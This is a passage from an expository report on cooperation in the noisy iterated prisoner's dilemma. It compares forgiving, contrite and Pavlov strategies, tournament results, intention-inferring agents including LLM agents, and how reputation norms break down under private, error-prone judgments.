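The formula also assumes that the game is endless and that a player knows what its partner stands to gain, and either assumption may be false. If each round has only a 90% chance of being followed by another, the safe limit falls to about 26%, and if the chance is two thirds or less, no forgiveness is safe. If the temptation is 5.5 instead of the assumed 5, the limit is one sixth, and a player that forgives a third of all defections gives its partner a reason to cheat.

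Even within the limit, forgiveness can hurt the generous player. At exactly one third, a partner that defects every second round averages 3, no more than it would by cooperating, while the generous player's average drops to about 2.17. The formula removes the incentive to cheat, but it does little to protect against a partner that is spiteful or badly designed.

Forgiveness also needs to be unpredictable. If a player retaliates only after two defections in a row, its partner can defect every other round without being punished, for an average payoff of 4 per round. Patience can still make sense with some partners. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber found in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* that successful human players in a noisy game often let a first defection pass.

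*The Complexity of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1997) describes a case in which forgiveness went wrong. At a US–Soviet conference in 1988, Axelrod asked a Soviet specialist in nuclear strategy and an American expert on international security to play the game in front of the audience. Each choice had a one-in-six chance of being reversed, and each player learned only about their own errors. The American defected six times in nine moves, five of them on purpose. The Soviet player took most of these defections for errors, because he expected Americans, and women in particular, to be cooperative. She had expected him to think so and took advantage of it, scoring 25 to his 15. Axelrod calculates that if both had played tit-for-tat and accepted punishment for their own errors, they would have scored 27 and 22.

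### Accepting punishment for one's own mistake

A generous player forgives some deliberate defections as well as accidental ones. Contrite tit-for-tat is more selective. A player using it retaliates against every unprovoked defection, but after defecting by mistake, it accepts one round of retaliation without defecting in response.

*The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) defines contrition in terms of "standing". Cooperating puts a player in good standing. Defecting puts it in bad standing, unless it was in good standing and its partner was not, in which case the defection counts as fair punishment. A contrite player defects in that case and otherwise cooperates.

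After A's slip in round 10, A is in bad standing. In round 11, A cooperates, which restores its standing, and B defects without losing its own. Both cooperate in round 12. Each player loses 1 point because of the slip. A partner that always defects gains an advantage only in the first round.

Wu and Axelrod point out that a contrite player can correct its own errors but not its partner's. If the partner plays ordinary tit-for-tat and defects by mistake, the contrite player retaliates, the partner copies the retaliation, and the alternating feud resumes.

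A perception error causes the same trouble even if both players are contrite. Suppose both cooperate, but A mistakes B's move for a defection. The players now disagree about who is at fault.

| Round | A's move | B's move | How A sees it | How B sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | B defected for no reason | All is well |
| 2 | defects | cooperates | A punished B fairly | A defected for no reason |
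| 3 | cooperates | defects | B defected for no reason | B punished A fairly |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | A punished B fairly | A defected for no reason |

Both players see every move correctly from round 2 on, but only another error can end their feud, because each counts its own defections as justified and the other's as provocations. Boerlijst and colleagues show that the average payoff falls to 2.5, as it does in a feud between two tit-for-tat players.

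An agent can be contrite only about mistakes it knows it made. The first translator could accept retaliation after his own network failed, but not after his partner's spam filter caught the file.

### Changing course after a bad result

A third repair, win-stay, lose-shift, does not track who is to blame. A player using it repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3, and switches if it earned 1 or 0. The rule is also known as Pavlov, and *Learning to cooperate with Pavlov* (Kraines and Kraines, 1993) compares this sort of adjustment to the way many animals learn from reward and punishment.

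When A defects by mistake, A earns 5 and B earns 0. A therefore keeps defecting and B switches to defection. Both now earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation after one round of mutual defection.

This also works after a perception error. If A sees B's cooperation as a defection, A believes it has earned 0 and switches to defection. The players then go through the same steps as before and return to cooperation. They don't need to agree on who started it, because both switch back to cooperation after a round of mutual defection.

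Pavlov's weakness is that it tries cooperating again after mutual defection, even with a partner that has no intention of cooperating. Against a partner that always defects, it cooperates every other round and averages 0.5. The partner alternates between 5 and 1, averaging 3, the same as it would earn from mutual cooperation. If there is any chance that the game will end, always defecting is strictly better for the partner than cooperating, because the 5 comes first.

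Boerlijst and colleagues propose a more cautious version, Prudent Pavlov, that returns to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. It recovers from both kinds of error. A partner that always defects now gets 5 only once every three rounds and averages 2.33, so cheating is no longer worthwhile in a long game. But accidents reduce the players' payoffs more. The table below shows what happens when both players use the same rule. The loss from a slip is averaged over the two players, because the one that slipped often loses less than its partner.

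| Rule | Average cost of one slip to each player | Recovers from a perception error without further errors? | Payoff to a partner that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | About 150 at 1% noise | No | 1 |
| Grim trigger | About 2 a round for the rest of the game | No | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (one third) | 1.5 | Yes | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 1 | No | 1 |
| Pavlov | 2.5 | Yes | 3 |
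| Prudent Pavlov | 4.5 | Yes | 2.33 |

No rule in the table is best in every column. Contrite tit-for-tat loses the least after a slip and concedes nothing to a persistent defector, but it depends on the players agreeing about what happened.

These results assume that both players move at the same time, and they change when players take turns, as people do with gifts or favors. Neill (2001) studied this version in *Optimality Under Noise*. After one error, two tit-for-tat players fall straight into mutual defection, since each copies the defection the other has just made. Two Pavlov players enter a repeating six-turn cycle and never return to steady cooperation. Contrite tit-for-tat does much better. When Boerlijst and colleagues simulated evolution in the turn-taking game, every run settled on contrite tit-for-tat or very similar rules.

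### Tournaments with noise

How well a rule does against a copy of itself is a poor guide to how well it does against a mix of other rules. In 1991 Bendor, Kramer and Stout ran a computer tournament with noise. Tit-for-tat did rather poorly, and the effective rules were generous, meaning they cooperated more than their partners did.

Wu and Axelrod then went back to the 63 rules of Axelrod's second tournament and gave every move a 1% chance of coming out as its opposite. Games lasted 151 moves on average, and they repeated the whole tournament 20 times. They tested four new rules against this field:

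- Generous tit-for-tat, which forgave 10% of defections, scored higher than all 63 original rules.
- Contrite tit-for-tat scored higher than all but five.
- Pavlov scored lower than 55 of the 63.
- A generous version of Pavlov scored lower than 48.

They also varied the noise level from 0.1% to 10%. Generous tit-for-tat was slightly ahead at low levels, and contrite tit-for-tat was slightly ahead above 1%.

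The 63 original rules were not designed for noise. To see what would happen once unsuitable rules died out, Wu and Axelrod ran a simulation in which all 67 rules started with equal shares of a population. Each rule's share then grew or shrank depending on how well it scored against the current mix. Generous tit-for-tat did well early on and then faded. Contrite tit-for-tat led by generation 1,000 and made up 97% of the population by generation 2,000. Both versions of Pavlov had fallen below one-millionth of the population by generation 100.

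Wu and Axelrod conclude that the best rule depends on whether the other players have adapted to noise. If they haven't, they won't correct their own mistakes, so someone else has to be generous. Once everyone corrects their own mistakes, generosity adds little, and cheats can still exploit it.

Boerlijst and colleagues found a similar pattern when they started with a population of pure defectors and added random new rules over time. With a temptation payoff of 5.5, 79 of 100 runs ended with contrite tit-for-tat or close relatives of it.

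However, both results depend on the kind of noise. The simulations included only execution errors, and players always knew when they had made one. Contrite tit-for-tat would probably not have reached 97% if players had also misperceived each other's moves, since two contrite players can't resolve that kind of error.

More recent tournaments have much larger fields. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving 1980s code running on modern computers. Without noise, tit-for-tat came first overall and won 63% of 25,000 reruns. With 1% noise, it lost first place, and average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. The new winner cooperated 61% of the time, while tit-for-tat cooperated 70% of the time.

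The winner was less cooperative than average, but this need not contradict the case for generosity, because Knight and colleagues reran the original field without a rule designed for noise, which Wu and Axelrod had included. Knight and colleagues say many of the original entrants would probably have built in error correction if they had known there would be noise. One of them, Otto Borufsen, had done something similar anyway. His program plays much like tit-for-tat, but it can break out of alternating feuds and mutual defection. Every 25 moves it also checks whether its partner seems random or mostly hostile, and if so, it starts defecting. It ranked above tit-for-tat in the noisy rerun.

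Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, ran about 45,600 tournaments, each with 3 to 195 randomly chosen rules. Fixed-length games lasted up to 200 moves. The main results on noise come from 1,150 tournaments with a noise level of at most 10%. No rule did well in every kind of tournament. Several of the best performers under noise were programs trained in noisy games, and Omega tit-for-tat, which was designed to break alternating feuds, also made the top fifteen.

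Glynatsi and colleagues found mixed evidence on forgiveness. Rules that were quicker to cooperate after a partner had exploited them tended to rank lower, with or without noise. Once they controlled for the rules' other traits, this penalty was about a fifth as large in noisy tournaments as in standard ones. The winners of noisy tournaments tended to forgive about half the time after being exploited, and few of them never forgave. So some forgiveness seems to help when moves can go wrong, but in a field this varied, many partners will exploit a rule that forgives everyone.

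More noise can also favor less forgiveness. In *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors* (Ioannou, 2013), simple programs evolved against each other while making errors both in carrying out their own moves and in perceiving their partners' moves. As errors became more likely, the programs that prevailed tended to tolerate defection less and cooperate less. One plausible reason is that when errors are common, a partner's defections are a weaker guide to what it will do next, and restraint is less likely to be rewarded.

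All the repairs so far apply the same policy to every defection of a given kind, whether or not this particular partner is likely to have meant it. Au and Nau's DBS instead learns how its partner normally behaves and uses this to judge whether an unexpected defection was an accident. It had the best record in the noisy tournaments of Glynatsi and colleagues, coming first in at least half of those it entered.

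## Does reasoning about the other's intentions help or make things worse?

Generous tit-for-tat forgives the same share of defections no matter which partner commits them. A player that estimates what its partner meant can instead forgive partners it has reason to trust and retaliate against the rest. How well this works depends partly on whether the partner also estimates intentions.

### How likely is it that a defection was an accident?

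Suppose a player thinks its partner will mean to cooperate with probability p, and the noise level is ε. The player then sees a defection. Either the partner meant to cooperate and slipped, which had probability pε, or it meant to defect and did, which had probability (1 − p)(1 − ε). By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, the chance that the partner meant to cooperate is

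pε / (pε + (1 − p)(1 − ε)).

At 5% noise, a player with 90% trust in its partner should put the chance that a defection was an accident at 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%. With 97% trust, the chance is 63%. Accident and intent are equally likely at 95% trust, or 1 − ε in general, where ε is the noise rate. A player therefore needs more trust to excuse a defection when accidents are rarer; at 1% noise, an accident is the more likely explanation only if trust is above 99%.

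A second defection in a row does much more damage than the first. If the partner means to do the same thing in both rounds and noise is 5%, each defection divides the odds of good intentions by 19 (0.95 / 0.05), and each cooperative move multiplies them by 19. For the player that began with 97% trust, a second defection lowers trust from 63% to about 8%. If the partner cooperates instead, trust returns to 97%.

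A player can be right to forgive a defection that was probably deliberate. With the usual payoffs, it loses 1 point a round if it mistakes a determined defector for an unlucky partner, but 2 points a round if it drives a well-meaning partner into mutual defection. If both mistakes would last equally long, the player should forgive whenever the chance of an accident is above one third. At 5% noise, this requires the player to have been about 90.5% sure, before the defection, that its partner meant well.

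### Waiting for more evidence

A player can wait before judging the other's intentions, since the next few moves reveal much more than a single one. DBS, a program by Au and Nau that did very well in later noisy tournaments, works this way. They took the idea from a British officer's story about the First World War. During a quiet spell at the front, a German salvo landed near men from both sides who were standing in the open. A German soldier climbed up and shouted that the Prussian artillery was to blame. Au and Nau think the British believed him because his unit had always behaved as if it wanted peace.

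DBS sorts rounds into four situations, according to what the two players did in the previous round. In each situation it looks for a fixed rule that the partner follows, such as "after we both cooperate, my partner cooperates". It starts by assuming that the partner plays tit-for-tat, and it adopts a new rule after a few consistent responses in a row. When the partner breaks a rule, DBS keeps the rule but starts counting violations, and it resets the count to zero when a move fits the rule. If the count passes a threshold, which was four in the most successful version, DBS treats the change as real and starts learning the partner's rules again. It chooses the move that would earn the most over the next 60 rounds if the partner kept following the same rules.

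Suppose DBS is cooperating with a tit-for-tat player when an error turns one of its moves into a defection without its knowledge. The partner retaliates. To DBS, this looks like a departure from the partner's usual behavior, so it keeps cooperating, and the partner cooperates again in the next round. A contrite player could have ended the retaliation this early only if it had known about its own mistake.

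The threshold has to be fairly high because accidents sometimes come in clusters. At 10% noise, a given player has an 84% chance of slipping twice in a row at some point in a 200-round game, and a 16% chance of slipping three times in a row.

A 2005 tournament with 165 programs used these conditions. The best version of DBS came third, with an average of 408 points a game. The two programs above it each led a team whose 19 other programs deliberately gave it points, and each team's average was below 380. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, came 30th with 388.4 points, and tit-for-tat came 33rd with 388.2.

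DBS led these simple rules by only about 5%. The lead came from being about as forgiving as tit-for-two-tats but less often exploited. Against the 105 programs that did not belong to such teams, DBS and its partner both cooperated in 54% of rounds, compared with 55% for tit-for-two-tats and 33% for tit-for-tat. DBS cooperated while its partner defected in 15% of rounds, compared with 20% for both simple rules.

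Learning about the partner was not enough by itself. Au and Nau also entered a program that tracked how often its partner cooperated in each situation but did not try to spot accidents. It placed around 30th in three of the five runs and around 70th in the other two.

Au and Nau admit that a "hypocrite" could exploit DBS by playing tit-for-tat most of the time and occasionally defecting for gain. Each deliberate defection would look like an accident, and DBS would drop it from the count after the next cooperative move. Counting defections over the whole game might expose such a partner, because it would defect more often than accidents could explain. Au and Nau suggest that a better version would use statistical tests.

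### When both players infer each other's intentions

In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) built an agent that uses the moves it observes and the known noise level to estimate what its partner meant to do. It also learns how the partner's intentions respond to events. When it plans, it favors moves that bring high rewards and moves that will reveal something about the partner. A comparison agent learns and plans in the same way but assumes every move was intended, so it can't consider that a defection might have been accidental.

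Mahadew and Shock tested both agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They ran each pairing 30 times with different random seeds, for 5,000 rounds per run. Against tit-for-tat, the agent that inferred intentions had a steady advantage until the noise level reached 25%, where the two agents did about equally well.

That advantage may be small. In the shorter runs that Mahadew and Shock used to tune the agents, the inferring agent and the comparison agent earned almost the same payoff against tit-for-tat. At 5% noise, they earned 2.78 and 2.77 a round, and at 10% both earned 2.57. Mutual cooperation differed a little more at 10% noise, occurring in 63% of rounds compared with 57%.

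The results were very different when the inferring agent played a copy of itself. At 5% noise, two inferring agents cooperated more than two comparison agents did. At 10%, the two kinds of pair cooperated about equally. Cooperation between the inferring agents collapsed as noise rose from 10% to 15%. Cooperation between the comparison agents declined only gradually.

In the table below, "trust" is the agent's learned estimate of the probability that its partner will intend to cooperate after a round in which both intended to. The last column shows how often both moves would be cooperative if neither agent ever intended to defect.

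| Noise level | Trust needed to excuse one defection | Trust learned by round 500 | Rounds in which both cooperated | Most that accidents allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 95.4% | 80% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 90.7% | 60% | 81% |
| 15% | 85% | 76.1% | 25% | 72% |

Trust was barely sufficient at 5% and 10% noise and fell well short at 15%. These figures are averages, and some runs near the collapse went much better than others.

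The collapse begins when A means to cooperate but slips, perhaps not for the first time, and B wrongly concludes that A has turned hostile. B then defects on purpose. A correctly infers that B meant it and retaliates, and B correctly infers that the retaliation was deliberate too. Both agents also treat these exchanges as evidence of how the other behaves. They trust each other less, so they are less likely to excuse the next accident and more likely to start another feud over it.

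Better detection would not help much, because the agents can already tell accidents from hostility. They judge a partner over five rounds and can attribute up to two defections to noise. Even at 15% noise, a partner that meant to cooperate throughout would stay within that limit 97% of the time, while one that meant to defect throughout would do so only 3% of the time. But at that noise level, the agents defect on purpose quite often. Based on the trust they had learned, the chance that a partner would mean to cooperate in all five rounds was 79% at 5% noise, 61% at 10% and 26% at 15%.

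Tit-for-tat can't enter this spiral because it has no beliefs about its partner that an accident could distort, so the inferring agent's trust in it stays high.

Two inferring agents did much better if they updated their models of each other less often. In the tuning runs at 10% noise, two agents that planned five rounds ahead both cooperated in 74% of rounds if they updated every 50 rounds, but in only 17% if they updated every five. Frequent updates gave too much weight to a short run of bad luck. Without noise, however, slow updates reduced cooperation from 98% to 92%.

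The agents' starting assumptions mattered even more. By default, they began with no particular expectations. When Mahadew and Shock had them start out expecting their partner to reciprocate cooperation, both agents cooperated in 71% of rounds at 15% noise, close to the maximum possible at that noise level. When the agents started out expecting defection, both cooperated in 14% of rounds.

In a stag hunt, inferring intentions made little difference, and cooperation never collapsed. Mahadew and Shock explain that nobody gains by exploiting a willing partner in this game, so it matters less whether a defection was deliberate. Their payoffs may also have contributed to this result. A lone stag hunter got 1, two hare hunters got 2 each, a lone hare hunter got 3, and a shared stag was worth 4 to each. With these payoffs, hunting stag is better whenever the partner is more than 50% likely to join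 in, so one stray move rarely changes what a hunter should do. Misread moves might do more damage in the stag hunt used earlier in this report, where the threshold is 75%.

The experiment has other limits. The inferring agent knew the true noise level and the comparison agent did not, so part of the difference may come from that knowledge. Mahadew and Shock mention that a comparison agent whose starting assumptions reflect the noise level recovers much of the advantage. The results of inference also depended on the agent's interest in learning about its partner. Without that interest, mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat at 10% noise fell from 70% to below 20%. The agents also learned as if the partner's way of responding never changed, which is false when the partner is learning too.

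### Asking why the partner defected

Once the spiral has started, each of these agents knows what the other intends to do but not why. B's first deliberate defection was a response to what looked like an attack, but A's model of B doesn't include B's beliefs. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that does consider the other agent's beliefs. Theory of mind is the ability to model what another agent believes, wants and intends.

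The Bayesian Reciprocator is an agent that weights its partner's payoff by b, the strength of its belief that the partner is a Bayesian Reciprocator too. Suppose it can give up 1 point so that its partner gains 3. Giving is then worth 3b − 1 to the agent, so it gives whenever b is above one third. Because b starts at one half, the agent gives to strangers.

Suppose Bob is such an agent and Alice refuses to give him anything. If Bob has just given to her, her refusal suggests that she is selfish. If Bob has just refused her, she may be selfish, or she may be a reciprocator who now thinks Bob is selfish. To tell a selfish refusal from a justified one, Bob has to infer what Alice believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this endless chain by assuming that both players know they have seen the same events. Bob can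 then estimate what Alice thinks by working out what any observer of those events would conclude.

The Bayesian Reciprocator competed in simulations of evolution, in which players copied whichever strategies earned the most. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, its competitors included tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay/lose-shift, and players that always defect. Without the Bayesian Reciprocator, cooperation broke down once the rate of execution errors exceeded 10%, but it survived at two to three times that rate when the agent was included.

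The agent forgives more readily as it becomes more confident that its partner is cooperative. Early on, when it puts that probability near one half, it is quick to interpret a defection as hostile, but it will excuse the same move from a partner with a long record of cooperation. Generous tit-for-tat is equally likely to forgive the defection in both cases.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that reasoning about a partner's intentions prevents the collapse that Mahadew and Shock found. The Bayesian Reciprocator starts with a 50% belief that its partner is of its own kind, and the other types it considers include every type it can meet in the simulation. It also assumes that a partner's type never changes, so a good reputation becomes hard to lose. Any of these might explain much of its resilience, and Mahadew and Shock got a large improvement from a favorable starting assumption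 alone.

Assuming that everyone has seen the same events causes problems when players misperceive them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also simulated players that met only once but could watch everyone else's encounters. In this setting, the Bayesian Reciprocator withstood execution errors above 20%, but selfish players took over once perception errors reached 7.5%. When two observers see different things and each thinks the other saw the same, a justified refusal can again look selfish, and contrite tit-for-tat fails for a similar reason.

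Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, studied a less ambitious kind of inference. Their player estimates how likely its partner is to cooperate after each kind of move, then cooperates at those same rates. Many fixed rules could not displace it, but it promoted cooperation best when ordinary tit-for-tat was absent. Two such players never settle on an estimate of each other, because each keeps changing to match the other.

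### Reasoning to different depths

Reasoning about a partner's thoughts can also go wrong between agents with identical goals, if they reason to different depths. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents choose between A and B for 15 rounds. Both agents earned 5 points in a round if they chose differently and nothing if they chose the same, so the maximum was 75. They began with matching choices and could not communicate.

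The agents all ran on Llama 3.3, but Mu and colleagues fixed how each one reasoned about its partner. A depth-0 agent did not try to predict its partner. A depth-1 agent assumed its partner had depth 0, and a depth-2 agent assumed its partner had depth 1.

When two depth-0 agents have both chosen A, they both switch to B and then both switch back. Two depth-1 agents each expect the other to switch, so both stay where they are. A depth-0 agent paired with a depth-1 agent succeeds at once, because the depth-0 agent switches and the depth-1 agent expects this and stays. Pairs whose depths differed by exactly one always scored 75. All other pairs averaged between 0 and 22, including a depth-2 agent with a depth-0 partner, so deeper reasoning didn't help when it relied on a wrong assumption about the partner.

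The same pattern appeared in a simulated kitchen where two agents had to cook and deliver soup. Pairs whose reasoning depths differed by one took about 44 to 51 steps, while the other pairs took 84 to 100, with 100 being the limit. A more capable model would not remove the problem if it followed the same instructions, because each agent's error is a wrong assumption about the other.

Mu and colleagues then built an agent that keeps all three hypotheses about its partner's depth and checks which one has predicted best. With partners of fixed depth, it scored 70 to 75 in the matrix game. But two of these agents playing together scored 0 if each always relied on its best hypothesis so far. Here too, mutual inference failed because both agents adjusted in the same way at the same time, so they kept colliding. Some randomness largely fixed this. When each agent chose a hypothesis at random, favoring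 those that had predicted well, they averaged 64 to 68.

An agent's reasoning depth can be hard to judge from its behavior. The adaptive agent usually classed a simple planning program in the kitchen as depth 0, but sometimes as depth 2, because agents at those two depths can make the same moves. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) describes the same problem in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players who reason to different depths may choose the same strategy while holding different beliefs. It therefore uses data on players' beliefs as well as their choices.

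A mismatch matters less when there are more ways to succeed. When Mu and colleagues tested less predictable agents with three options instead of two, mismatched pairs averaged 35 to 66 points. Well-matched pairs averaged 47 to 74, so some of them now did worse than some mismatched ones.

### When does inference beat a fixed rule?

Mahadew and Shock did not compare their agent with generous tit-for-tat, but generous tit-for-tat's payoff at higher noise levels can be calculated from the same two chains of moves as its payoff at 1% noise. The table shows the average payoff per round when both players use the same approach.

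| Noise level | Generous tit-for-tat (forgives one third) | Inference with no initial expectations | Inference that expects reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.86 | 2.84 | 2.91 |
| 10% | 2.74 | 2.69 | 2.87 |
| 15% | 2.64 | 2.11 | 2.81 |

Generous tit-for-tat, which uses no prior information about its partner, slightly outperforms inference without initial expectations at the two lower noise levels and does far better at 15% noise. Inference does best when it starts from a favorable assumption about the partner, which was roughly true here.

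By the same calculation, generous tit-for-tat earns 2.69, 2.51 and 2.39 points a round against an ordinary tit-for-tat player at 5%, 10% and 15% noise. The inferring agent earned 2.78, 2.57 and 2.37 in the tuning runs, so inference is slightly better at 5% and 10% noise and about equal at 15%.

The case for inference is stronger when partners vary widely. A generous player forgives a third of the defections of a partner that never cooperates, however long the game lasts. An agent that keeps a record can stop after a few rounds and forgive only partners with a better history. This probably explains much of DBS's success against varied opponents. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), it had the highest median payoff across 50,000 tournaments with 5% noise, though it took six times as long to run as one of its closest rivals, a program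 trained in noisy games.

A record of a partner's past actions is of little use if the two meet only a few times. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues ran simulations in which players could learn only from their own encounters. Selfish players beat the Bayesian Reciprocator when a pair met fewer than three times, and it needed more meetings to beat them when actions went wrong more often.

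## How does one misjudgment spread through a group?

Two agents that rarely meet twice can't reward or punish each other directly, but each can find out how the other has treated third parties. In what game theorists call indirect reciprocity, agents help those they hold in good standing, and each decision to help or refuse changes the agent's own standing with whoever sees it.

The standard model is the donation game, a simple form of the prisoner's dilemma. A donor can give up an amount c to give a recipient a larger benefit b, and then the two part. Refusing always leaves the donor better off at the time. Helping benefits the donor only because observers may later help in return, so the donor depends on how they interpret what they saw.

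### How one wrong opinion becomes nine

Ann, Ben, Carl, Dee and Eve play this game in changing pairs. Each holds a good or bad opinion of each of the other four, and all 20 opinions start out good. All five judge by the same rule: a donor should help good people and refuse bad ones, and a donor who does otherwise is bad.

| Event | Who changes their mind | Bad opinions so far |
|---|---|---|
| Carl helps Eve, but Ann mistakes this for a refusal | Ann now thinks Carl is bad | 1 |
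| Ann refuses Carl while Dee is away | Ben, Carl and Eve now think Ann is bad | 4 |
| Ben refuses Ann | Ann and Dee now think Ben is bad | 6 |
| Dee refuses Ben | Ben, Carl and Eve now think Dee is bad | 9 |

Nobody has knowingly broken the rule. Ann made one mistake and Dee missed one event, yet nearly half the opinions in the group have turned bad. Ann and Dee still think well of each other, as do Ben, Carl and Eve, but the two sides have begun to refuse to cooperate with each other. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) note in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* that a population can split into hostile camps this way even though everyone follows the same norm.

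### Three ways to judge a donor

The five friends use a rule called stern judging. The table compares it with two other common rules, using the definitions in *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation* (Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin, 2019).

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
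| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

Under image scoring, observers judge a donor only by whether the donor helped. Uchida and Sasaki (2013), in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, explain how this spreads bad reputations even when everyone sees every act. A donor who refuses to help a bad person becomes bad, and so does anyone who then refuses to help that donor. If everyone helps only the good, 2% of intended help fails, and observers misjudge 2% of acts, a formula from Radzvilavicius and colleagues gives only about 34% good opinions in the long run.

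Simple standing and stern judging avoid this by excusing those who refuse to help someone with a bad reputation. Simple standing resembles the test that contrite tit-for-tat applies between two players. Stern judging is stricter because it also condemns those who help someone with a bad reputation. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) found that stern judging emerged in simulations of evolution, and they attribute this to its lack of ambiguity.

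Stern judging works very well if everyone shares one correct record. A donor whose help fails by accident is judged bad only until their next turn, when helping someone good restores their good standing. Uchida and Sasaki give the long-run share of good members as 1/(1 + ε), where ε is the chance that intended help fails. If ε is 5%, about 95% of members are in good standing at any time.

### Why stern judging fails when records are private

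Suppose each member keeps a private record, and Ben and Dee watch the same donor. If they agree about the recipient, they will also agree about the donor, unless one of them misjudges the act. If they disagree about the recipient, one thinks the donor should help and the other thinks she should refuse. Whatever she does, only one of them will approve, so they will then disagree about two people instead of one.

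Let d be the probability that two observers disagree about a given person, and η the probability that exactly one of them misjudges an act. If everyone sees every act, then after each member has acted once,

new d = d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η.

For any small η above zero, d rises until it reaches one half. As with tit-for-tat, less noise only delays this. If observers misjudge 1% of acts, η is about 2%. Starting from full agreement, d is then about 17% after everyone has acted 10 times, 43% after 50 times and 49% after 100.

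When a share x of the group thinks well of someone, two observers disagree about that person with probability 2x(1 − x). This probability equals one half only if x is one half, so in the long run half the group thinks well of any given member, as if everyone had formed their opinions by tossing coins.

Uchida and Sasaki prove that the same thing happens if observers miss some acts. They also simulated a group of 100 in which observers missed 1% of acts and misjudged 1% of the rest. Nearly everyone still agreed about everyone else after 50 acts, but after 5,000, or about 50 per member, the record of who thought well of whom looked random.

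Half the group also thinks well of a member who never helps, so that member receives as much help as anyone else without helping anyone.

Simple standing can repair some disagreements. If Ben and Dee disagree about the recipient and the donor helps, both think well of the donor. They end up disagreeing about her too only if she refuses.

### The "leading eight" with private opinions

Simple standing and stern judging are two of the rules known as the leading eight. Ohtsuki and Iwasa found these eight by checking every rule that labels people good or bad based on the donor's action, the recipient's standing and the donor's previous standing. The eight rules keep cooperation stable if everyone in the group agrees on who is good and who is bad.

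Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested all eight rules without that assumption by simulating groups of 50 players. Each bystander had a 90% chance of seeing an interaction and, if they saw it, a 5% chance of mistaking help for refusal or the reverse. Helping cost the donor 1 and gave the recipient 5. In each simulation, players could follow one of the eight rules, always help or never help, and they tended to copy whoever was earning more. The table shows how common each behavior was in the long run.

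| Rule available to players | Follow the rule | Always help | Never help |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (no common name) | 30.0% | 4.3% | 65.8% |
| L2, consistent standing | 89.1% | 0.3% | 10.6% |
| L3, simple standing | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| L4 (no common name) | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| L5 (no common name) | 0.5% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| L6, stern judging | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| L7, staying | 24.4% | 5.5% | 70.1% |
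| L8, judging | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |

The 50% for L8 is misleading, because its followers end up thinking that everyone is bad and never help anyone.

Rules L3 to L6 fail because someone in bad standing can regain good standing by refusing to help someone else in bad standing, so people who never help can become good by refusing each other. In a separate test, Hilbe and colleagues mixed followers of a rule with equal numbers of players who always helped and players who never did. Followers of these four rules judged 31% to 50% of those who never helped to be good.

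Consistent standing is like stern judging except when two people in bad standing meet. The donor then regains good standing by helping, whereas under stern judging the donor would have to refuse. This difference is enough to keep defectors out, but cooperation still rarely exceeded 65%. Hilbe and colleagues show that a group using consistent standing always recovers from a single disagreement if there are no further errors. But recovery can take so long that new errors occur before it is complete.

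These players never talk to each other and can choose from only three strategies. In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) prove that cooperation can be stable even when judgments are private and noisy, and they find that moderately simple rules do best. Cooperation still collapses under several of the rules that looked best in theory.

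### Agreeing on who is good

The most direct remedy is to give everyone the same record. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024) notes that cooperation can come close to 100% if an institution broadcasts its verdicts and rarely makes mistakes. However, members benefit from the verdicts whether or not they help pay for the judging and broadcasting, so a group that solves its original free-rider problem may face another over funding the institution.

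A shared record can also be wrong. If the whole group had accepted Ann's version of events, everyone would have refused Carl until he had a chance to redeem himself. The damage would have stopped there if Carl had gone along with a verdict he knew was false. If he had instead treated each refusal as an injustice, he would have started refusing people himself.

Gossip can bring opinions into closer agreement without an institution. *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023) compares gossip in which members adopt the views of randomly chosen peers with gossip in which they consult a single source. The two forms are mathematically equivalent when the amounts of gossip are matched.

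A little gossip doesn't help much, as a simple version of the single-source case shows. Suppose that after each act, every observer has probability Q of replacing their own opinion of the donor with that of one randomly chosen member, who is the same for everyone. This multiplies the probability that two observers disagree by 1 − Q², because only pairs who both consulted the source are certain to agree. In the stern-judging example with 1% misjudgments, long-run disagreement falls from 50% to 40% if Q is 10%, to 24% if Q is 20%, and to 5% if Q is 50%.

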